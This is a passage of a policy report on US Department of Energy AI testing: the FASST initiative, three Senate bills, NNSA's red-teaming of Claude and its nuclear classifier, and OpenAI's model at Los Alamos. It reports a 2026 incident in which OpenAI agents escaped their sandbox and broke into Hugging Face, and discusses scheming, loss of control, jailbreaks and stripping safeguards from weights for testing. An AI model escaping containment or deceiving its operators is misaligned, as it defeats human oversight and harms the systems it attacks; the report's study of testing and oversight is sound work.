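Supporters of FASST mainly argued that companies would not do this work. Stevens said that DOE had talked to AI companies and found them interested in science, but unable to afford to train models on the enormous amounts of data the laboratories produce. DOE had the data, the supercomputers and scientists from many fields in one system. Stevens had a stake in FASST, since Argonne would have received some of the funding, but outside experts also saw a case for DOE. Das noted that the department provided about 90 percent of the computing in a national pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI resources.

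She added the condition that DOE should complement the private sector, not replicate it. Scientific models met this condition easily, at least in 2024, because few companies were training models on nuclear physics data. It is harder to meet for cyber tests, since AI companies and specialist firms run them too. DOE's strongest case for running cyber tests would be that it has things these companies lack, such as the control-system sites in Idaho and Washington State and permission to handle secret results.

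Stevens (2024) also argued in his slides that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks and neglected investment in non-commercial AI. If others who planned FASST agreed, that would help explain why testing was such a small part of it. The executive order already covered most of the department's safety work, while scientific AI had no comparable programme.

Kaushik called FASST arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative, but he also gave the clearest warning about it. DOE planned to train some models on classified data, and he thought that an adversary who got into such a model would have "a single point of attack" for extracting secrets. He had raised the same concern in his 2023 statement to the Senate. He called for advanced cybersecurity and systems with security built in from the start, not for DOE to abandon the idea.

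DOE could reply that it already ran separate computers for open, controlled and classified work. Separate computers keep outsiders away from a classified model, but they do not stop an authorized user from extracting secrets that he or she has no need to know. This problem would be smaller in tests of a company's model, which would contain no classified data unless the laboratory added some. But a laboratory that held several companies' unreleased weights would be an attractive target.

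Supporters were also asking other scientists to give up time on the supercomputers. Stevens responded that DOE would need to build more of them, which made the plan depend even more on money from Congress.

### How FASST ended

DOE reopened the comment period in December 2024, citing "overwhelming public interest" and several requests for more time. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) set a new deadline of February 17, 2025, four weeks after the change of administration. The notice still described FASST as a "proposed" initiative, seven months after Turk announced it.

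FASST ended after the change of administration. No law required DOE to continue it, and the order that Stevens had cited as its mandate was no longer in effect, so the new administration could drop it without asking Congress.

Later programs took up several of FASST's aims under other names. A law that Congress passed in July 2025 led DOE to plan a partnership with companies to prepare the laboratories' scientific data for AI and develop models with it, according to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*. This plan resembled FASST's data and models pillars. In November 2025, the White House (2025) issued an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which replaced FASST.

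## The bills that would have put AI testing in the laboratories

FASST had no basis in law, but senators from both parties had tried to give DOE's AI testing a firmer legal footing. The TEST AI Act of 2023 would have had DOE help the standards institute NIST build testbeds. The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 would have set up a programme on AI risks as part of a much larger plan to build AI at DOE. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have required companies to take part in DOE tests of their most powerful models. By December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

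A Senate bill goes first to a committee, and most bills go no further. If the committee votes to report a bill, often after rewriting it, the bill joins a list called the calendar and the full Senate can vote on it. Any bill that has not become law expires when the two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### The TEST AI Act

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. His cosponsors were Democrat Dick Durbin and Republicans John Thune, Marsha Blackburn and Jim Risch. All but Thune represented states with national laboratories, so they had a local interest in bringing the work there. New Mexico has Los Alamos and Sandia, Durbin's Illinois has Argonne, Blackburn's Tennessee has Oak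 Ridge, and Risch's Idaho has Idaho National Laboratory.

The U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have required NIST to establish testbeds in coordination with DOE, other agencies, companies and universities. Researchers would have used them to develop guardrails and study how people might misuse AI systems and what makes the systems fail. DOE and the Commerce Department would have signed an agreement giving NIST and other agencies access to DOE's staff and facilities. The agreement would also have had to allow for a classified testbed, if necessary, and for yearly assessments of AI misuse, particularly in the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

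The bill was vague about hacking. Misuse could include a criminal using a model to break into a company, but the only attacks the text mentioned were attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a chatbot into revealing private data. NIST could have complied by studying those attacks on a red-teaming platform, without building a cyber range.

The bill did not require AI developers to take part in the testbeds. It also set no deadline and authorized no money.

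The sponsors' main argument for involving DOE was its computing resources. According to *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, a fact sheet on the 2023 bill from Senator Luján's office, DOE was the only federal agency with "the computing and data resources necessary to build and test advanced AI systems". This is a good reason to build models at the laboratories but a weaker reason to test them there, because testing takes far less computing than training a large model. The classified testbed was probably the better argument, because the weapons laboratories are among the few organizations with somewhere to check whether a model gives away nuclear weapons secrets.

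On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee agreed to report the bill with a substitute text, according to LegiScan's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023). The full Senate never voted on it, and the senators tried again the following year (CDO Magazine, 2025).

Luján, Durbin, Blackburn and Risch introduced a new version on May 7, 2025. Peter Welch of Vermont joined them, but Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, did not. The U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) is much narrower than the 2023 bill. NIST, working with DOE, would run a pilot programme to find out whether testbeds are a practical way to develop "measurement standards" for the AI systems that federal agencies use.

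A measurement standard is an agreed way of measuring something, so that different testers get comparable results for the same system. AI testing lacks many such standards. A standard could, for example, fix the token budget and the number of attempts, or at least require testers to report them. The pilot would therefore mainly produce testing methods, with results for particular models as a by-product.

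Under the bill's schedule for the pilot, the Commerce and Energy secretaries would have 180 days after enactment to sign an agreement on access to DOE's staff and facilities. Commerce would then have 90 days to set up a working group of at most ten people from government, companies and universities, and the group would have a year to write a strategy. NIST would build testbeds based on the strategy, try out standards on them and have outsiders review the results. The testbeds were due within two years of enactment. If everyone used all the time allowed, NIST would have only about three months to build them, so it would probably have to start with equipment DOE already owned.

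The strategy had to cover eight qualities of an AI system, including reliability, capability, privacy, bias and security. The only example given for security was a system's tendency to leak data. The classified testbed, the yearly assessments of misuse and the reference to weapons of mass destruction were all gone. The Energy Secretary would decide what access to DOE's facilities NIST needed, making it easier for DOE to keep a busy site like Idaho's power grid out of the pilot.

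The TEST AI Act of 2025 also provided no funding and placed no duties on developers. NIST would tell Congress what money and staff it needed only after the first demonstration. According to Senator Durbin's office (2025), the bill would lay the groundwork for broader national standards, so the sponsors may have wanted to start with something small enough to pass. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025).

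### The Department of Energy AI Act

Manchin and Murkowski's bill was far larger, and most of it was about building AI. The text that the U.S. Congress published in July 2024 would have given DOE 180 days to establish FASST. It would also have required DOE to choose national laboratories, by competition, to run at least eight AI research and development centers. Each center would have brought together people from laboratories, universities and companies, set a research goal and planned how to reach it within seven years. The centers' tasks were to speed up the safe use of AI in science, energy and national security and to help the US keep its lead, but did not include testing companies' models.

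The bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for FASST as a whole. Each center would receive at least $30 million a year, so eight centers would take at least $240 million, a tenth of the total. Another tenth had to go to education and training. DOE could divide the remaining $1.9 billion or so among supercomputers, data, models and everything else. The bill set no minimum for testing, so the risk work would have had to compete with the supercomputers for funding.

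The bill assigned that work to an "AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program". The Energy Secretary would consult the secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, and then evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems. The only specific product the bill required was a taxonomy of risks relevant to DOE's missions.

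One of the taxonomy's seven required entries was the ability of AI "to assist in generation of malware and other cyber and adversarial threats" serious enough to endanger national security, for example by destabilizing critical infrastructure. Others covered nuclear weapons information, chemical and biological threats, deception, and acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions.

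These entries would not necessarily have led to a hands-on cyber test. A model can help write malware without touching a network, and testers can measure that help with questions and coding tasks. The entry on autonomy does not cover a model that breaks into a power company on a hacker's orders, because the model is doing what the hacker intended. DOE could have built a hands-on test under its general duty to evaluate risks, but the bill set no method or deadline for one.

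The bill also listed testbeds for work on AI and "cyberphysical systems", in which computers control physical equipment, among the resources that DOE should support. Idaho's existing control-system platforms would fit that description. But the testbeds were meant to speed up scientific and technical progress, and the bill did not connect them to the risk programme.

DOE would have sought partnerships with companies and protected the information they shared, but no developer would have had to submit a model. The models the risk programme was most certain to test were therefore DOE's own, which FASST would have produced in large numbers. The bill defined a "foundation model" partly by its ability, or potential ability after easy changes, to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security. Read literally, the bill required DOE to develop "best-in-class" models with this ability.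 The drafters had probably borrowed the definition from Biden's order, which used it for models the government wanted to monitor.

On November 21, 2024, the Senate energy committee reported the bill with a new text. Most importantly, the new text removed the $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million for each center and the fixed share for training. It still required DOE to open at least eight centers and to hire and train at least 500 researchers. Congress could still have funded all this through an appropriation, but the bill no longer gave the spending committees a target figure. Descriptions of the bill as a $12 billion plan are therefore true only of the first version.

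The committee also somewhat expanded the bill's coverage of hacking. It added cyber threats to the list of dangers that DOE should develop AI to counter, and cybersecurity to DOE's research on AI risk. In the taxonomy, it changed "cyber and adversarial threats" to cyber and adversarial "tactics, techniques, and procedures", a phrase security professionals use for the way an attacker works, from the first break-in to the final damage. The new wording is closer to what a cyber range measures. The committee also added two entries to the taxonomy, one for an AI system's own vulnerability to hackers who want its data and one for emerging or unforeseen risks.

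A new section dealt with foreign visitors to the laboratories. According to its findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023. DOE's intelligence office would advise the laboratories about risky visitors from certain countries, and DOE would report to Congress whenever a laboratory ignored the advice. The section was the only part of the new text that authorized funding, with "such sums as may be necessary" through 2032. Although it was not about AI testing, a company would surely want to know who could access its model weights before sending them to a laboratory.

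The bill reached the Senate calendar six weeks before that Congress ended. The Senate did not vote on it, and it lapsed in January 2025, the same month Manchin left the Senate. Some web pages still describe it as pending.

Of the later bills that take up parts of the idea, the closest is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced on February 26, 2026. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*, NIST, DOE and the National Science Foundation would run a testbed programme that uses the national laboratories to evaluate the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems. The bill would also give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name of the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute. An earlier version passed the Commerce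 Committee by voice vote in 2024. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* adds that the bill includes safeguards against cyber threats that use AI, and work on red-teaming at NIST. Much like the TEST AI Act, the bill gives the Commerce Department the lead and the laboratories a supporting role.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It would require DOE to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and developers of the largest models would have to take part.

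The duty would apply to developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden's order had used the same number to decide which companies had to report to the government. The threshold is fairly easy to apply, because a company knows roughly how much computing it has used, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It would exempt a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking but cover a huge model for predicting the weather. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Because Congress is usually slow to act, the threshold could easily go out of date.

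DOE could ask a developer for a model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of how the company designed and trained the model. The weights would be especially useful for a hands-on cyber test, because with them a laboratory could run the model on a closed network and try to remove its safeguards without the developer's help.

A company that did not cooperate could not deploy its model. The bill defined deployment as releasing or selling a model, or otherwise giving people outside the company access to it, including by publishing it as open source. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum.

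The bill would have banned the release of a model only if its developer did not take part in the testing. A developer that gave DOE everything it requested could still have released its model, even after receiving a report that the model was dangerous. DOE would have used the results to recommend ways of containing risks and to help Congress write permanent rules.

The bill was less clear about whether a developer would have to wait for the result. It gave DOE no time limit for finishing a test and did not define "participate". If a company only had to hand over its materials to comply, it could release the model before the testers had learned anything. If it had to wait until they finished, a shortage of staff at DOE could delay a product for months. DOE or the courts would have had to settle this, and it would probably have become the main dispute between the department and the companies.

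The testers would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition included weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (deceiving the people who design or operate the system) and loss of control. Some of these terms were very broad. Loss of control, for example, included any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot writing 300 words when its operator asked for 200. DOE would have had to choose a narrower meaning to get useful estimates.

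The bill did not name hacking, although a cyberattack on a water plant would fit both the infrastructure and the weaponization entries. It required red teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors, and tests that matched real-world jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Those requirements suit a red-teaming platform. DOE could also have run cyber ranges, but the bill would not have required it to.

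The bill also did not name the national laboratories. It placed the programme "within the Department of Energy", so the Secretary could have used laboratory staff, headquarters staff or outside contractors. DOE would almost certainly have turned to the laboratories, because it had only 90 days to begin and they already had people and secure computers. A new range on the scale of Zero Energy would have been hard to finish in that time, so the first tests would probably have been question sets and red-teaming. Sandia's emulated networks would probably have been the quickest way to add hands-on work.

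The bill authorized no funding, and nothing in its text let DOE keep fines to pay for the testing. A small team could have started with DOE's existing money, but a standing programme with classified tests, expert red teams and independent assessors would have needed its own appropriation.

The bill would also have required DOE to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, leaving about nine months to collect evidence after the deadline for setting up the programme. The plan would have covered possible licensing rules and ways to monitor AI hardware. DOE would also have had to develop options for dealing with "artificial superintelligence", including nationalization. The programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

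### The case for and against mandatory tests at DOE

The sponsors' strongest argument was that voluntary testing depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer can refuse to provide a model, offer only a version with its safeguards on, or withdraw if the results are embarrassing. Blumenthal made this point at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the day after the White House and several AI companies signed a voluntary safety pledge that Trump described as "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Blumenthal said companies could simply stop being morally bound.

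The hearing was about a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. The incident is good evidence that hacking ability needs careful measurement, but Hawley and Blumenthal's bill might not have prevented it. The agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox, a closed environment for running AI, and the bill's ban applied only when a company gave outsiders access. DOE could have asked for a model earlier, but the company could have kept using it internally during the tests.

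Laboratories that ran such tests would face the same danger, since a model that could break out of a company's sandbox might also break out of a poorly built range. Idaho and Sandia have long run attacks on isolated networks, but mostly with human attackers who were not trying to escape, so their existing isolation may not be good enough.

DOE is a good choice for part of the work. A test might show how a model could shut down a pipeline, and the government would want to keep that result secret. Few other agencies have both classified networks and engineers who understand the equipment.

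However, Kaushik's warning that FASST could create a single point of attack applies even more to this bill, since one department could hold the weights, code and training data of every leading American AI company. The bill required classified testing, which would help, but it did not specify how DOE should store what it collected or when to delete it. Federal trade secret law would still apply, though companies would probably have wanted more protection. DOE could reduce the danger by testing a model on the company's own computers and requesting the weights only when it needed to change the model. The bill would have allowed this, since DOE did not have to request everything on the list.

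Independence is another difficulty, because DOE often builds AI with the same companies whose models it tests. Pacific Northwest's ALOHA project, for example, relied on Anthropic's model. A department that needs a company's help with its science programmes may hesitate to publish an unflattering report about that company's products. The bill would reduce this problem by providing for independent third-party assessments, but only "to the extent feasible".

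The Commerce Department was also a serious alternative, because it already had AI testers at CAISI. A new DOE programme would have had to hire or borrow from the same small group of experts. The case for compulsory testing does not depend on which department runs it, and Commerce had already agreed with DOE in 2024 to use the laboratories' expertise. Congress could therefore have made testing compulsory and left CAISI in charge, with the laboratories handling the nuclear and control-system tests.

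Opponents in the Republican leadership objected to new rules in general. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A mandatory test could slow a release, especially if DOE had few testers. But this objection is weaker against the bill than it would be against a licensing system, because the bill sets no pass mark. A company that cooperated promptly would mainly lose time, and a deadline for DOE would have limited the delay.

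### The push for a vote in 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and so had little reason to hand AI testing to DOE. Almost a year later, in September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. After the warning, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. In the letter, which Solender quotes, they pointed to the recent hacking by swarms of AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

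The timing was bad because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and Johnson had signaled that it would not act on AI before then. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even there, a bill with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor still needed much more support.

Thune was also negotiating with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan that competed with Hawley and Blumenthal's. It would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The stall did not help the DOE bill, whose sponsors still had no agreement from the leadership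 to hold a vote.

On September 30, Hawley called for a different kind of law, one that would make companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He predicted that developers would give more attention to how they train their models if they had to pay for the damage. Liability would not require a government testing programme, although prior testing would make it easier for courts to decide whether a company had been reckless. By November, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had a liability bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act.

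According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That improves the prospects for some mandatory rule, but not necessarily for testing at DOE. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals on frontier model safety, none of which would put DOE in charge. Their sponsors prefer the Commerce Department, NIST, Homeland Security or a new agency.

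The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act does not appear to have left the Commerce Committee by December 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, along with the TEST AI Act of 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley could reintroduce the Risk Evaluation Act. Even if every Democrat supported it, they would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. They would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

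### The three bills side by side

| | TEST AI Act (2023, 2025) | Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run the tests | NIST, with access to DOE's staff and facilities | DOE, after consulting the NSA and other agencies | DOE |
| What they would test | 2023: AI systems in general, including for misuse. 2025: ways of measuring AI systems that federal agencies use | AI risks relevant to DOE's missions | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
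| Role of the national laboratories | Facilities and expertise for NIST | At least eight AI research centers; no specific testing role | None named |
| Hacking | Not named; could fall under misuse in the 2023 text | Yes, in the list of risks; no hands-on test required | Not named; could fall under infrastructure and weaponization |
| Developers' duty | None | None | Take part and hand over materials on request, or face a ban on deployment and fines of at least $1 million a day |
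| Money authorized | None | First text: $2.4 billion a year for five years. Reported text: no figure for AI work | None |
| Where it stopped | 2023: committee approved it in July 2024, but the Senate never voted. 2025: still in committee in June 2026 | Reached the Senate calendar on November 21, 2024; lapsed in January 2025 | No sign of progress beyond committee by December 2026 |

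## Frontier models inside the weapons laboratories

AI companies were able to bring their models to DOE without a new law. While Congress considered the bills, Anthropic let NNSA question its Claude models about nuclear weapons, and OpenAI put a model on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. Ten of the national laboratories also joined a federal task force on testing AI. This work is the nearest precedent for a classified cyber test at the laboratories, although the Anthropic and OpenAI projects had little to do with hacking.

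### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The physics of power reactors also helps to explain bombs, so a chatbot that is useful to engineering students could also be useful to a weapons programme. An AI company cannot easily find out how useful, because staff without security clearances (government permission to see secrets) cannot check a model's answers about warhead design against classified information at the weapons laboratories.

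In April 2024, Anthropic began working with NNSA, whose staff first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it for purposes such as developing weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Firstpost reported that Amazon's cloud computing business helped Anthropic prepare Claude for the tests. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

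Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been public since June 2024 when NNSA examined it. The pilot therefore shows that cleared experts can test a company's model in secret, but not that they can do it in the few weeks before a launch. The pilot also tested the model's answers, and that kind of test is much simpler to set up than one that needs a network for the model to attack.

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that officially put NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports that NNSA had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic testing" with the US AI Safety Institute and the NSA. The memorandum gave unclassified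 testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks to the AI Safety Institute, the American Institute of Physics reported. DOE's official role in testing was then at its high point, but it did not include leading on hacking.

That instruction lasted less than two years. In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that rescinded and replaced Biden's, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NNSA can still test models if companies agree, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it and NNSA were continuing their evaluations.

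NSPM-11 also gave DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until about October 2026, to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure advanced AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The partnerships could include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and better protection for data centers. A red team could attack a company's data center to find weak points or test what the company's model can do, though the stated purpose of securing the technology fits the first better. The memorandum also told White House officials to plan a dedicated "AI test range" for national security uses, which could equally be a cyber range or a place to try out military software.

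### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard together. They produced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and concerning ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, and NNSA could not share some of its knowledge of nuclear weapons because it was classified. NNSA instead wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see, and Anthropic turned it into the classifier.

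To check the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic generated synthetic prompts modeled on examples from NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were over 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked them against the right answers. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

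In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it appears. Since there were none, every error was a missed weapons query, so a 5.2 percent miss rate and a 3.8 percent overall error rate imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were weapons queries. If the test used about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless prompts would still have had about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

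A 2 percent false alarm rate would matter a good deal in real use, because weapons queries are very rare. If 10 of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 200 harmless ones.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending Claude dangerous prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not publish detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic, so the best evidence of accuracy still comes from the synthetic prompts.

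Anthropic offered the approach to other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but published nothing about what the red team had found. Outsiders know how well the filter did in one test, but not whether Claude ever gave NNSA's experts an answer that would have helped someone build a weapon. The only detailed public account also comes from Anthropic, whose product NNSA was testing.

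### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the installation and that researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share the models.

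Los Alamos first had to move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network. NNSA (2025) reported that the model was running there by August 28, 2025, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified it as o3. OpenAI must therefore have allowed a copy of the model's weights onto Venado.

The laboratories wanted to use the model more than to test it. NNSA listed work on how plutonium ages, guardrails against biological threats, the design of experiments and the running of its facilities, but did not mention hacking. It said Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing how well the company's models reason.

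The installation took seven months from the announcement. Much of that time probably went into moving the computer, and a second model should be quicker to install. But seven months is too long for a test before release. Under the June 2026 order on cyber testing, developers can give federal officials early access for up to 30 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. To test a model in that window, a laboratory would need a computer, a network and an agreement with the company in place before the model arrived.

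### Hosted weights and remote access

Most people who use a commercial model never have a copy of its weights. Their computer sends a prompt over the internet to the company's servers, which run the model and send back an answer, so they need no special hardware.

This arrangement creates problems for a secret hands-on cyber test. The model needs the result of each command, so the scaffold includes the target network's output in the next prompt. If the target were a copy of a real utility's control system, the company's servers would gradually receive a description of that system and its weaknesses. The company could also change the model or its filters between attempts, which would make the attempts hard to compare.

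With hosted weights, the company puts a copy of the model on a computer that the laboratory controls, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. The computer can be on a network with no connection to the internet. Prompts and answers then stay inside the laboratory, and the testers can run exactly the same model as often as they like.

In return, the laboratory must supply enough suitable processors to run the model and guard the weights against theft, including by its own staff. Someone has to carry in each new version, and if the software fails, the company's engineers may not have the clearances to come and fix it.

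A hosted model may also behave differently from the public one. Some safeguards are part of the weights, because the company trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs on the company's servers, such as Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and a hosted copy will lack them unless the company supplies them. Their absence helps testers measure the model's full ability but makes the test less informative about what a criminal could do with the public product.

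A laboratory that holds a model's weights may still be limited in what it can do with them. With full access, testers could retrain the model to stop it from refusing requests, but the company might forbid this or install the model so that staff can run it without being able to open its files. NNSA did not say in its announcement whether Los Alamos could alter o3. For a cyber test, the agreement would have to explicitly allow such changes, or the company would have to supply a version without safeguards.

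Some arrangements fall between these two. For example, a company can run a model on a cloud provider's secure servers, which keeps the prompts in a protected environment without making the laboratory look after the weights. The choice is also open at the NSA. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that it wanted access to "all" the models. ExecutiveGov reports that this access could mean using a company-hosted service or running the model in a government-controlled environment.

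Venado would be a poor place for a hands-on cyber test because an AI agent with hacking tools would be running on a network that holds classified weapons research. Such agents can escape containment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A laboratory would do better to set aside a smaller computer connected only to the range.

### The TRAINS task force

Both projects involved one company and one part of DOE. In November 2024, the Commerce Department created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the government's testers together. The US AI Safety Institute chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; the National Institutes of Health; and DOE with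 ten of its national laboratories.

The task force covered cybersecurity from the start, along with critical infrastructure and nuclear, chemical and biological risks. Its members agreed to share experts and facilities, develop new ways of testing models, and run joint red-teaming exercises. In principle, this was the most promising route to a cyber test at a laboratory, because it connected the people who had the cyber ranges with the office that had the agreements with AI companies.

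Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) was one of the ten. Its two representatives were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's research investment in generative AI. PNNL (2024) quotes Baweja as saying that the task force would let experts evaluate models before companies deployed them. The laboratory also had the model water plant, where its researchers had Claude rebuild an attack the following summer. But the researchers presented that work as a way to help defenders, and neither PNNL nor Anthropic described it as a TRAINS project.

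The task force continued under the new administration and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026 under CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. That month CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies could take part and regularly gave their views through TRAINS, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

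These are most of the conditions a classified cyber test needs, including early access and models without safeguards. But NIST did not say which agencies took part in each evaluation or where any classified test took place, so it is unclear how much the laboratories contributed.

TRAINS does not appear to have published a cyber result of its own. CAISI published several evaluations under its own name, including research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may not have covered everything, since CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and NIST listed the assessment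 in its news.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House at the end of June to let CAISI resume publishing research. He argued that open findings help other researchers and AI companies, and that CAISI and the NSA could work together, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

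It is unclear whether TRAINS still meets. The last public sign of it dates from May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the office's duties under its new name, lists coordination with DOE on evaluations but does not mention the task force. It also limits the office's lead on national security risks such as hacking to "unclassified evaluations". The task force may still be working without publicity, but it is easy to neglect because it depends on a small office without a permanent head.

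### From nuclear secrets to hacking

NNSA's role in the Claude tests was hard to dispute because very few people outside the weapons laboratories and their overseers are allowed to know whether an answer about warhead design is correct. With hacking, testers can see whether a model has broken into a network, and AISI needed only a password hash to prove it. The NSA has its own experts, and private firms build cyber ranges and test models. So the rule that laboratories may work for other agencies only where the private sector lacks the capability is easy to satisfy in nuclear testing, but in cyber testing DOE would have to show what it adds.

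It could do this most easily for operational technology, where some of what the laboratories' engineers know about weaknesses in the grid is sensitive. Even there, the engineers are not the only experts, since utilities and equipment makers know their own systems well.

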